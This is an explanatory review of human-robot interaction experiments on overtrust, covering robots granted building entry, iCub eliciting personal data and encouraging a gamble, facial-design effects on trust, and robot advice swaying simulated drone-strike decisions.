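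People seem much more willing to obey a robot that appears to have a job, even without help from an expressive face. Lone residents were four times as likely to let the robot in when it seemed to be delivering cookies, and almost everyone the researchers asked believed that it was. The cookies, the logo and the extra sentence all appeared together, so it's unclear which was most persuasive, but none was a facial expression or a gesture. Booth and colleagues also note that several of the Georgia Tech volunteers gave the lit-up "Emergency Guide Robot" sign as a reason for following that robot.

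*Social exposure* (Global Security Mag, 2019) reports similar evidence from an office, where 40% of staff unlocked a door and held it open for a robot that asked to enter a secured area. When the robot carried a pizza box from a well-known chain, staff readily accepted it as a delivery robot and seemed less inclined to question why it was there.

Groups at Harvard were far more willing than lone residents to let the plain robot in, probably in large part out of curiosity. Groups that let it in tended to laugh and talk about how cool it was. One woman admitted she had helped the delivery robot only so she could share the video on Snapchat. Another resident kicked the robot to see what would happen, although his group let it in. When a member of a third group asked the robot whether it had a swipe card, it just repeated its request, and the group let it in anyway.

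Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as an instance of overtrust, which assumes what they set out to test. A resident who lets in a robot carrying cookies may have correctly judged that it was very unlikely to do harm. They may also have felt it would be rude to shut the door on it, a possibility the researchers raise themselves.

People hold doors for other people, too. The Harvard paper cites a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts (95%). The agents succeeded more often than the robot did, even when it carried cookies, although airport security was looser in 1999 than it is now.

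Trust did play some part. People who said they trusted autonomous systems more were more likely to have helped the robot, with a correlation of 0.38. But they answered this question after the encounter, and someone who has just let a strange robot into their home has a reason to say they trust machines.

The bomb results got the most attention. Someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb in 15 trials, and people helped it in 13 of those (87%), compared with 51% of the remaining trials. But some of them mentioned the bomb only in the interview afterwards, so the result doesn't show that they all knowingly helped a robot they thought could kill them. According to the paper, the interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they had had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question prompts people to list worries, including ones that hadn't occurred to them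 at the door. The difference between 87% and 51% was also not statistically significant.

Some residents may well have thought of a bomb while facing the robot and still let it in. Booth and colleagues suggest that they assumed someone else would deal with the problem, since guards and resident staff look after these buildings. If so, they misjudged what other people would do more than they misjudged the robot.

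### Personal questions and a gamble

The robots in these two buildings had little or no expression to win people over. iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child, is much more expressive. Lights behind its face cover form expressions, its lips appear to move as it speaks, and it makes eye contact, blinks and seems to breathe.

Aroyo's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, describes an experiment in which 61 Italian adults played a treasure hunt with the robot iCub. "Social engineering" is the security industry's term for manipulating people into giving away information or acting against their interests. The robot copied a con artist's approach by first getting people to talk, then helping them, and finally asking them to take a risk.

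In a chat before the game, iCub asked for each person's date of birth, the names of their boss, partner and pet, their Facebook username and other facts that websites use to check someone's identity. Ninety-two percent of people answered every question. On average, they rated the questions 2.4 out of 7 for intrusiveness, and most said they would have told a person the same things.

Answering iCub was less reckless than it looks, because everyone had signed a consent form that required the researchers to keep their data confidential. Five people gave a clearer example of overtrust when they said they felt more open with iCub because a machine couldn't have hidden motives or judge them. A researcher was listening in and timing iCub's lines, and a robot's operator can have hidden motives even if the robot has none.

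The office experiment included a similar conversation with a robot. Global Security Mag reports that the researchers got such details from all but one participant, so a friendly robot can probably collect personal information quite reliably. Neither experiment had a human or a faceless machine ask the same questions, so neither shows that people answered because of the robot's appearance.

In the game, people had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50. iCub pointed to hiding places and gave hints, all of them correct. People almost always searched where it pointed, and they relied on it more as the eggs got harder to find. By the fifth egg, everyone who didn't find it where iCub pointed went back for another hint instead of searching somewhere else. This trust was well calibrated, since the robot had never been wrong.

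When someone found all five eggs, iCub offered a bonus round. They could keep the €7.50, or look for a sixth egg and get €15 if they found it and nothing if they didn't. The robot added, "I think you should give it a try!" All 37 people who got this far took the gamble, including 16 who had scored above 90% on a test of risk aversion.

To break even, they needed a 50% chance of finding the egg. Only 16 of the 37 found it (43%), so the gamble was worth about €6.50 on average, a euro less than they already had. That is a small mistake, and people who had just found five eggs could reasonably expect to find another. The money was also a prize they had won minutes earlier in a game, which people may risk more freely than their own savings. (In the end, Aroyo paid everyone €15.)

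It isn't clear how much iCub's advice influenced the gamblers. 62% of them said that the robot had affected their decision. But on average, the gamblers touched its chest to accept about a second before it finished speaking, and the encouragement came at the end. A television also displayed the words, so some people may have read the encouragement early. Others had probably already decided. To measure the advice's effect, the researchers would have needed a second group who got the same offer without the encouragement.

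The people who gambled and lost liked iCub more afterwards and rated its ability more highly, which is odd because its advice had just cost them money. They may not have blamed the robot for the loss, since it hadn't hidden the egg and had helped them find the others.

In another experiment in the thesis, a very human-like robot used its authority to try to get people to do socially inappropriate things. Most realised that the requests were morally wrong but eventually gave in, and they held the robot morally responsible. They weren't misled about the requests, so their obedience is hard to describe as trust.

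iCub and this second robot were both physically present, which may matter more than how they looked. Bainbridge, Hart and Kim (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, compared a robot in the room with the same robot on video, and people complied more with the one in the room. The robot's face was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

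People may trust a robot more when it is physically present. They may also find it harder to snub one in front of them than one on a screen. Either would help explain why the Georgia Tech volunteers were so much more obedient than people who met a guide robot online.

### Reasons other than trust

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, point out that the Georgia Tech team asked its volunteers whether using the robot meant that they trusted it. A question like that can suggest the answer. Weerawardhana's team asked people why they would comply, without mentioning trust.

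Researchers described three encounters with an unfamiliar robot to 50 people recruited online. In the first, a fire alarm is sounding and the robot asks people to follow it. In the second, it asks for their driver's licence or other ID. In the third, it says that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and tells them to unplug its internet cable. The table shows what share said they would comply, and how that changed if a specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had deployed the robot.

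| | No information about who sent it | Sent by a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over ID | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 32% | 44% |

Hardly anyone wanted to refuse the robot in the fire, but the explanations from those who would follow it sound more resigned than confident. One person wrote that "my only option is to follow". In terms of the earlier example of the visitor and the guide robot, the loss from going alone seemed so high that even a poor guide was worth following. But most people refused to hand over their ID, even if a security guard had sent the robot.

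Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that a fire is a bad test of trust because people don't feel they have a choice, and that unplugging the cable is a bad test because people don't see much risk in it. They consider asking for ID the best of the three, since people see both a risk and a real option to say no. If they're right, some of the most dramatic demonstrations of overtrust come from situations that are poor tests of it.

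Earlier in the research, 46 people watched videos of robots making the same requests, and some invented a purpose for the robot. One participant assumed that the robot asking for ID was checking whether visitors were allowed to be in the office. Others judged the robot by ones they knew from home or from films like *Star Wars*. Visitors in Hertfordshire may also have invented a reason for the robot's request, since they could easily imagine that the friend wanted the letters gone. A person who makes up a good reason for a request no longer has to decide whether to trust a robot that asks for something strange.

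All of these people were predicting their own behavior, and what they would really do could differ a lot. The Harvard residents who opened the door to the plain robot might well have predicted that they wouldn't.

### How people stop checking

People can overtrust a robot even when it asks nothing of them. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, had 110 people imagine leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day, they could either go on a jungle trip, which meant watching an enjoyable video, or take a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and phone for help. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row.

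On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in the robot rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. The number of checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. By the end, 64 of the 110 cats had died (58%).

More cats died than the average number of checks would suggest. If everyone had kept checking on 2.3 random days a week, between 30% and 45% of the cats would have died, depending on whether a check on the third day would have come in time (0.67³ ≈ 0.30 and 0.67² ≈ 0.45). A large group of people had therefore probably almost stopped checking.

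People saw the feeding results only on days when they checked, so after three weeks the average person had seen about eight successful feedings, not 21. A simple rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet is to divide 1 by the number of trials plus 2. Here that is 1/(8 + 2), or a 10% chance of failure each day. That risk is low enough that it might tempt people to skip a day, but too high to justify no longer checking on a cat.

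The cat dies only after several failures in a row, but these are more likely than they might seem, because a jammed feeder usually stays jammed until someone fixes it. If each day's feeding had an independent 0.1 chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. With a jam, however, one failure makes the next very likely. Someone who assumes that the robot will work again by tomorrow underestimates the harm a single fault can do, even if they are right about how often faults happen.

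An early warning lowered trust only briefly. Before the trip, some people watched a video of the robot preparing food properly and others watched it fail. The failure cut their initial trust from 6.5 to 3.5, but after a week of good results the two groups were at 7.6 and 6.8. Good or bad customer reviews had a smaller initial effect, which also faded. Neither the videos nor the reviews had a significant effect on how often people checked or how many cats died.

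Boredom might explain some of these results. The cats were imaginary and the jungle videos were more fun, so people had little to lose by taking a risk. Participants who owned a pet lost fewer cats than the others (51% compared with 63%), but this difference could be due to chance. Politeness can't explain the results, because the robot never asked anyone for anything. Nor can the robot's face, because the experiment varied only the robot's record, the opening video and the reviews.

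Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge another objection, that anyone would trust a machine that had worked so many times. This is true, but such trust also makes the problem hard to solve. A fairly reliable robot gives people a long run of good experiences, so the more reliable it is, the fewer people will be watching when it breaks.

### Children, patients and older people

Most of the people in these experiments were young adults. The average age was 21 in the Harvard dormitories, 26 in the cat experiment and 31 in the treasure hunt, and the oldest visitor to the Hertfordshire house was 60. Robots for teaching and care are meant for people who are much younger, much older or ill.

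Very young children don't seem to believe everything a robot tells them. *What? That's Not a Chair!* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five used a robot's earlier errors to judge whether to trust it, much as they would with a person. However, the experiment failed to replicate some other findings from earlier research.

However, a child has to notice a robot's error to hold it against the robot. A four-year-old can tell when a robot is wrong about what a chair is, but not whether it is right about a new word or a medicine. A robot teacher or nurse would have the most influence in those unfamiliar cases.

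Adults can have the same difficulty when they are ill or losing their memory. Salem and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning robot that reminds a person with dementia several times to take the same dose of medicine. A healthy adult would probably remember taking the first pill and ignore the second reminder. The person with dementia has the robot because they can't rely on their own memory, so they would struggle to notice its mistake, and an overdose could seriously harm them.

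Refusing may also be harder for someone who needs a machine to get out of bed than it was for the Harvard residents, who could walk past the robot and forget about it. Ullrich and colleagues see no obvious reason why older people would overtrust machines less often than the young adults they studied.

Care robots also stay with people much longer than an experiment lasts. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one major mistake with severe consequences. In the cat experiment, many people had nearly stopped checking after three good weeks.

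## What makes a robot's face look trustworthy?

People meeting a robot for the first time can see its face but don't yet know how reliable it is. They judge human strangers by their faces too, and very quickly. *Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts* describes an experiment in which people rated others' character after seeing their faces for a tenth of a second. The ratings closely matched those for faces shown for a full second. In a later experiment, people judged trustworthiness at better than chance after seeing a face for 33 milliseconds.

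People also tend to agree about who looks trustworthy. Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, report that Americans and the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who have no access to global media, form similar impressions. But these impressions have limited accuracy at best. Two photographs of the same person can give impressions that differ as much as those from photographs of two different people. Even so, how trustworthy someone's face looks helps predict online lending decisions and death sentences.

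People's first impressions of a face are mostly about intentions. In studies that look for patterns in ratings of many traits, whether a person seems to mean well or ill typically explains 30% to 60% of the variation, and how capable the person seems explains another 10% to 30%. But when a robot leads people the wrong way, the cause is usually a lack of ability, not bad intentions.

Sutherland and Young also describe how people mistake a passing expression for a lasting trait. Someone who is briefly angry seems like an untrustworthy person, and so does someone whose resting face looks a little angry. People eventually relax their faces, but a designer can give a robot a permanent faint smile.

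### Why people read character into machines

Song and Luximon (2020), in *Trust in AI Agent*, reviewed 45 studies of human, product and robot faces. People see faces in the fronts of cars and in electrical plugs, and they judge those faces by some of the same features as human ones. Song and Luximon attribute this to evolution, arguing that faces mattered so much to our ancestors that we notice them everywhere and interpret them by analogy with human faces.

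Learning may matter as well. *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training* describes experiments with Greebles, which are invented non-human figures. After a short training in which some Greebles were more trustworthy than others, 40 people saw Greebles for a tenth of a second each and rated their trustworthiness in line with the training. They did this about as well for Greebles they had never seen. In principle, people could learn to judge robots usefully by their faces, but only if manufacturers reserved certain faces for their more reliable robots.

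### Childlike faces

Designers often give social robots big eyes and round heads. *What's in the Chinese Babyface?* defines a babyface as a round face with big eyes, high eyebrows, a narrow chin and a small nose. The hypothesis behind giving a robot a babyface is that people know babies are harmless and extend that belief to anyone or anything with similar features.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, found some support for this in three experiments with 858 Chinese students. The students read about a character who could divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, and estimated how likely the character was to do it. They thought babyfaced people were less likely to do it than mature-faced people, and cute AI avatars less likely than plainer ones. A childlike name, with no face shown, lowered the estimate by about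 10 percentage points. Zhang and Liu acknowledge that the students may have expected these characters to be passive rather than kind, since diverting the trolley takes action.

Zhang and Liu summarise earlier research in which people saw babyfaced adults as friendlier and more trustworthy but also less competent. If the same is true of robots, a babyfaced guide robot might convince people that it means well but make them doubt that it knows the way. That would reduce overtrust in its navigation, unless people infer its ability from its apparent goodwill, as Lee and See suggest they might.

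### Eyes and mouths

In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) tested childlike features on Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Thirty-two people sat in front of the robot and saw eight faces in turn, with eyes that were large or small and round or narrow, and eyebrows that were thin or thick. For each face, they rated statements such as "The robot is reliable" and decided how many tokens to entrust to the robot in a trust game.

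Faces with round eyes averaged 4.31 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.75 for faces with narrow eyes. People also entrusted more tokens to the round-eyed faces, though the paper doesn't report how many more. Thin eyebrows did slightly better than thick ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Eye size made almost no difference overall (4.05 for large eyes and 4.01 for small ones).

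That last result contradicts the hypothesis, but the design of the faces may explain it. Participants called the large eyes "very intense" and "alien in appearance", and Barrow and Moore think they made the eyes too big. Among the round-eyed faces, those with small eyes were rated 4.47 on average and those with large eyes 4.15. These ratings don't support the claim in *Botson* (2026), a paper about a low-cost social robot, that the experiment showed people trust exaggerated, baby-like features more than realistic proportions.

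A bigger problem with the design is that people had to rate the robot's reliability by its looks alone. Each person rated eight faces in a row on a robot that did nothing else, so only the face could have changed their answers. They never found out whether the robot returned any tokens.

Song and Luximon (2024), in *When Trustworthiness Meets Face*, avoided the first of these problems by showing each of 211 people, recruited online, only one of six pictures of a robot. The robot had round or narrow eyes and an upturned, neutral or downturned mouth. On a nine-point scale of qualities like honesty and credibility, round eyes scored 6.02 and narrow eyes 5.51. The mouth mattered more, with a downturned mouth scoring 5.02, a neutral one 6.15 and a smile 6.16.

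So the smile didn't raise the robot's rating above that of a neutral mouth, but the frown lowered it by more than a point. When a study finds that people trust friendly robots more than unfriendly ones, the friendly face may have raised trust, or the unfriendly one may have lowered it. Only the first would contribute to overtrust, by making people trust a robot more than they would if it had a plain face. But these faces were shown in still pictures, and a smile might have more effect on a robot that is talking to someone.

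### From stated trust to choices

In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018) had 72 adults play a game with a robot and measured both what they said about it and what they did. Each person mixed a drink for an alien by making ten choices, such as which ingredient to use, each with only one right option. The robot, SociBot, has a human-like head with a projected face that blinks and moves its lips. A hidden experimenter controlled the order of its advice.

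Players started with 20 credits. A choice cost one credit, or two if the player asked the robot for help, and a right answer earned four. Players didn't find out which answers were right until the end. For half of them, the robot had upturned eyebrows and lips, the features that earlier research had found people trust most in human faces. For the other half, its eyebrows and the corners of its mouth turned down. Both gave advice in the same bossy manner ("Definitely, choose honey!").

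The friendlier face raised stated trust from 4.38 to 5.29 out of 7. It had a smaller effect on behaviour. People asked the friendlier robot for help an average of 5.31 times out of ten, compared with 4.25 for the other robot. The face explained about 19% of the variation in stated trust, after adjusting for how much people had trusted a neutral-faced version of the robot beforehand, and 6% of the variation in requests for help.

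One extra request in ten is a modest and uncertain effect. Based on the published figures, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about two requests in ten. The count also measures how often people asked for the robot's advice, not how often they rejected it after hearing it.

The table compares the effects of the different faces. The last column shows each gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, so that results on different scales can be compared.

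| Comparison | Average scores | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Round or narrow eyes (Barrow and Moore) | 4.31 and 3.75 out of 7 | 0.5 |
| Round or narrow eyes (Song and Luximon) | 6.02 and 5.51 out of 9 | 0.3 |
| Neutral or downturned mouth (Song and Luximon) | 6.15 and 5.02 out of 9 | 0.6 |
| Friendly or stern face, stated trust (Ghazali and colleagues) | 5.29 and 4.38 out of 7 | 0.9 |
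| Friendly or stern face, requests for help (Ghazali and colleagues) | 5.31 and 4.25 out of 10 | 0.5 |

The effect on requests was about half as large as the effect on stated trust. Stated trust also didn't reliably predict who asked the robot for help. The correlation was only 0.15, which could easily be chance. For example, men reported more trust in the robot than women did, but women asked it for help slightly more often.

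Ghazali and colleagues found that liking the robot accounted for the whole effect of its face on stated trust, but not for the face's effect on requests. The first finding is less informative than it sounds because the liking and trust questionnaires both included items on whether the robot was trustworthy, sincere and honest, so their results were bound to agree.

The face had a much larger effect on how angry people felt. On a five-point scale, those who played with the stern robot reported 1.46 points more anger towards it than those who played with the friendly one, although it spoke no more rudely. Yet people who resented the robot asked for its help about as often as those who didn't. In this game, at least, a friendly face made bossy advice easier to bear, but feeling less resentful didn't make people more likely to ask for it.

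No one played the game with a neutral-faced adviser, so the experiment can't establish whether the friendly face raised trust or the stern one lowered it. However, people rated the friendly face 0.53 points more attractive than the neutral face they had seen earlier, and the stern face 1.69 points less attractive. If trust followed the same pattern, most of the gap in trust came from people's dislike of the stern face, as it did with the downturned mouth.

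### The same robot behind every face

Projected faces are useful for experiments because researchers can change the face without changing the rest of the robot. Because only the face differed, the robot people trusted and the one they distrusted were equally reliable. If one group in the alien game asked for help the right number of times, the other group must have asked too often or too rarely.

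Help cost one extra credit and a right answer earned four, so asking made sense only if the robot was at least 25 percentage points more likely to be right than the player was alone (1 ÷ 4 = 0.25). Players couldn't work out how often to ask, because they had no results to estimate this difference from and the robot's eyebrows didn't show how accurate it was. The friendly face may have caused overtrust, or it may have corrected an unreasonable reluctance to ask.

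In *Facial Anthropomorphic Trustworthiness Scale for Social Robots*, Song, Luximon and Luximon (2023) showed people pictures of robot faces and asked what made a robot look trustworthy or untrustworthy. From the answers and earlier research, they built a 17-item scale with four parts: ethical concerns, capability, positive feelings and human likeness. The scale is meant to help designers make robots that appear trustworthy, and sharing one scale makes it easier to compare faces. Its capability score measures only how capable a robot looks, which can be confused with how capable it is.

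It also isn't clear how long a first impression lasts once people have seen a robot work. In the cat-feeding experiment, the effects of good and bad reviews faded as people gained experience with the machine. A face might have a more lasting effect because people see it every time they use the robot. Sutherland and Young report that impressions of human faces are often hard to change and can affect behaviour even when people have better information. The experiments on eyes and mouths ended too soon to test whether this is true of robot faces.

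### Appealing faces

Some research on robot faces concerns companion robots, which are largely meant to be lovable. In *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?*, Yip and Macdonald (2026) used Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a swinging tail and no face. They gave 24 volunteers augmented-reality headsets that overlaid virtual faces on the robot and played matching sounds. The faces were animal-like, robot-like, emoji-style, anime-style or just a pair of eyes.

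The University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) reports that volunteers ranked animal-like and anime-style faces highest when judging how clearly each design expressed emotion, how much empathy they felt for it and how well its face and voice suited it. These rankings don't measure trust in the robot's ability, and a person can be fond of a robot without believing what it tells them.

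Some volunteers felt that "animalese", the nonsense speech of characters in the game *Animal Crossing*, suggested greater intelligence than the other sounds.

When researchers do ask about trust, cuteness has no clear advantage. *Calm beats cute* had people compare four designs for a breathing companion robot, two at a time, and judge which looked more trustworthy. A calm, meditative humanoid won an average of 2.00 of its three comparisons and a cartoonish one won 1.80, a difference that could be due to chance. A machine-like design won only 0.46. People clearly preferred a softer look to a mechanical one, but they were judging a robot meant to be soothing and might choose differently for one that lifts patients.

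How a robot behaves can matter more than the style of its face. In *Embarrassment in HRI*, people's opinions of a robot averaged 86.1 when it had a human-like face and 84.3 when it had an anime face. They averaged 91.8 when it behaved neutrally, but only 74.3 when it ridiculed them. Opinions were no higher when it was empathic than when it was neutral, averaging 89.5.

### Faces that look almost human

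Making a robot look more human may not always make it seem more trustworthy. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, but feel revulsion when a robot looks almost, but not quite, human. He called this drop in affection the uncanny valley.

Mathur and Reichling found an uncanny valley in how much people liked the faces of 80 real robots (abstract reprinted by MindBlog, 2015). They also used an investment game to test whether the valley affected trust. *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (2016) concludes cautiously that the valley "may subtly alter" how people behave towards robot partners. The evidence that near-human faces are unpleasant is therefore stronger than the evidence that people refuse to trust them.

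Eerie faces unsettle people almost at once. Yam, Gong and Xu (2024), in *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, showed people 91 faces ranging from mechanical to human. Some people saw each face for 50 milliseconds and others for three seconds, and both groups found the faces about equally eerie. When people sorted the faces into humans and robots in a second experiment, the eeriest faces weren't the hardest to sort, so Yam and colleagues doubt that people feel uneasy because they're unsure what they're looking at. *Understanding the Uncanny*, which tested 72 people with pictures of 60 robots and humans, concluded instead that ambiguous faces and faces with odd features both put people off.

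Studies that use pictures may exaggerate how much a robot's appearance matters in person. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* describes an experiment in which people met one of two robots three times, either Geminoid HI-2, which closely resembles a human, or the more mechanical Robovie R2. People rated Geminoid as eerier (3.31 compared with 3.01), but the robot's behavior made almost as much difference. Robots that behaved negatively were rated 3.30 for eeriness, compared with 3.03 for those that behaved positively. Eeriness also fell slightly between the first and third meetings, from 3.25 to 3.11, although that drop could be due to chance.

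*Botson* cites research in which people trusted very human-like robots less than ones that looked like typical robots, while *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites studies in which human-like features made people trust machines more. Both findings can be true if a few human features increase trust but a near-perfect likeness doesn't. People who trust a near-human robot less aren't necessarily judging it more accurately, because an eerie face reveals no more about a robot's reliability than a sweet one. Unease also might not stop people from obeying a robot. People in Holbrook's virtual emergencies were more likely to follow humanoid robots, and someone who finds a robot creepy may still assume that it knows the way out.

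## Do gestures, gaze and displays of care or competence change what people do?

In the alien game, a friendlier face changed what people said about a robot more than how often they asked for its help. Gestures, gaze and tone of voice might influence decisions more, because people see and hear them while the robot gives advice.

In *Designing Persuasive Robots*, Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012) tested whether a humanlike robot's body language and voice affected how 32 people responded to its suggestions. Depending on the version, the robot used bodily cues such as gestures and gaze, an expressive voice, both or neither. People complied significantly more when the robot used these cues, and bodily cues were more persuasive than vocal ones.

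Only the robot's manner changed, so the experiment shows that expression can affect behaviour as well as opinion. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though, because each group would have had only eight people if the groups were equal. The result also doesn't show overtrust, because taking a robot's suggestion can be a good idea. Researchers need a robot whose advice isn't worth following to test for overtrust.

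### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a robot like that. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its own opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They weren't told that the robot's opinion was random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

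The first experiment involved 135 people and RoboThespian, the humanoid that Holbrook and Wagner's team also used in their virtual emergencies. The robot was either in the room or projected life-size on a screen, and it gestured, changed its expression and said things like "I don't agree". When it disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and in 61.9% they went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire. When it agreed, they changed their identification in only 1.2% of cases, which is a useful baseline for how often people changed their minds without being contradicted.

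The robot's physical presence made no difference to these results, although Bainbridge and colleagues had found that people complied more with a robot in the room than with one on video. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that their robot was so humanlike in both versions that physical presence added little.

People would have done better to ignore the robot. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed, it was right only if the person's first answer was wrong, which happened about 28% of the time.

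The robot's disagreements with people were only a weak clue that it was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues point out that people could have guessed this from how often it disagreed. If a robot is right 90% of the time and a person 72% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about a third of rounds (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 ≈ 0.32). In 12 rounds, such a robot would disagree six or more times about 16% of the time by chance. Participants never found out who had been right, so they had little way to tell a random robot from an excellent one.

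Their mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task, when nobody had shown them evidence of this and the robot had warned them that it could be wrong. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Anyone who believes the robot is better should usually defer to it when they disagree. People who thought the robot more intelligent also changed their minds more often, which suggests that they weren't just being polite. This is better evidence of overtrust than most of the evacuation experiments provide, because the researchers measured what people believed about the robot and knew how bad its advice was.

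The second experiment tested whether the robot's human likeness was the cause. The researchers recruited 423 people online and gave each person one of three virtual robots.

| Robot | Changed identification after it disagreed | Rated intelligence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke, gestured and changed expression | 67.9% | 4.00 |
| Plain machine that spoke the same words | 68.9% | 4.17 |
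| Plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box | 65.1% | 3.97 |

People changed their minds about three more times per hundred disagreements with the humanoid than with the machine with the text box. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at roughly 0.06 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for the effect of a friendly face on requests for help in the alien game. The plain machine that spoke was at least as persuasive as the humanoid, so the face and gestures seem to have added nothing to the speech. People gave in two-thirds of the time to a machine that had no face and didn't react to anything they did.

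The humanoid didn't seem significantly more intelligent than the others either, so its small advantage over the text box probably didn't come from looking cleverer. Changes in people's confidence suggest that its expressions may have worked mainly through social pressure. Those who stuck to their answer lost 10.6 points of confidence (out of 100) when the humanoid disagreed, but only 7.1 when the text box did. Those who gave in gained 2.6 points with the humanoid and 6.8 with the text box. The humanoid made it less comfortable to hold out, but its answers were no more convincing.

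These results may not apply to every kind of advice. Most people expect a machine to be good at recognising images, whatever it looks like. Holbrook and colleagues think a humanlike robot could have a bigger advantage in tasks like negotiating or judging someone's intentions, where a face and gestures might suggest a relevant skill. The participants also knew no one would really die, although the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

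People may be more sceptical when a robot gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". Nobody mentioned following it blindly, but few people would describe themselves that way, and a person can distrust an adviser's morals and still agree with its advice.

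### Robots as authorities and as peers

A robot's manner can also suggest that it is in charge, which can make it less persuasive. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021), a social robot tried to persuade 32 participants to change their answers on difficult attention and memory tasks. It acted either as an authority or as a peer, and it controlled monetary rewards or penalties. The peer was more persuasive, and so was a robot that offered rewards instead of threatening penalties. The result for authority is the opposite of what we would expect from the Georgia Tech researchers' suggestion that their volunteers might have seen the evacuation robot as an authority figure.

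Saunderson and Nejat had expected the authority to be more persuasive, as it typically is when both parties are human. They suggest that people may not have accepted a robot as a legitimate authority, or may have found it domineering, or may have felt that it threatened their freedom to choose. Saunderson emphasised legitimacy when he spoke to Popular Science for *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*

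If legitimacy is the reason, this result is compatible with what happened at Georgia Tech, because a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" has an obvious claim to give directions in a fire that a robot taking charge of a memory test lacks. Still, the memory-test experiment weakens the argument that people obey robots out of a general respect for authority.

*Authoritative Robots* describes a much larger experiment, in which 942 people watched videos of a robot online. The researchers designed four behaviours to give the robot an authoritative presence: it held open-ended conversations, varied its reaction times at random, moved at an uneven speed and noticed what people were doing without looking at them. Compliance went up, but people thought the robot had less authority.

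These behaviours must have worked in some other way. Perhaps a robot that hesitates and moves unevenly seems more alive, or seems to have a person controlling it. Participants in this study only watched videos and, as with the imagined encounters in the study by Weerawardhana and colleagues, people could behave quite differently with a real robot.

According to the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Saunderson's main advice to designers is to make social robots collaborative instead of dominant. That makes sense for a robot that encourages someone to do their exercises, but if a friendly manner makes good advice more persuasive, it probably does the same for bad advice. People tend to notice when a robot orders them about, and some resist, but they have less reason to be on guard against a helpful companion.

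### An encouraging robot that works alone

In many of these experiments, a hidden person controls the robot or the researchers script its behaviour. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* describes an in-person pilot study that Heron and Lau ran in late 2025 with a robot that worked entirely by itself. Twenty-nine people each spent about 25 minutes alone in a room with Misty II, a small mobile robot that can change its facial expression, and tried to solve the mystery of a missing lab robot. First they had to pick the culprit out of 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. Then they searched technical logs to work out where the missing robot was, with or without Misty's help.

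The neutral version of Misty answered questions and otherwise said little. The "responsive" version tried to detect frustration or hesitation and offered help without being asked. It gave encouragement in 36% of its exchanges and expressed empathy in 13%, while the neutral version did neither. The responsive version also used words like "we" and "let's" in 42% of exchanges, compared with 5%.

The main analysis covers 24 people, because in the other five sessions Misty's speech recognition failed too often to sustain a conversation. On the questionnaire about feelings, the responsive robot scored 67 out of 100 for trust and the neutral one 39. On the questionnaire about performance, the scores were 77 and 59. People who worked with the responsive robot got 66% of the answers right, and those who worked with the neutral one got 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

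The responsive robot was also more useful than the neutral one, so people may have trusted it more because it helped them more, and not just because of its caring manner. It gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral version, made unhelpful contributions in 2% instead of 8%, and contributed reasoning about three times as often. In the suspect task, where people depended on the robot, 9 of the 14 people with the responsive version found the culprit (64%), compared with 3 of the 10 with the neutral one (30%). That difference could be chance in such a small study.

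Heron and Lau acknowledge that they tested several behaviours together. They found that trust didn't significantly correlate with how well people did. But with only 29 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

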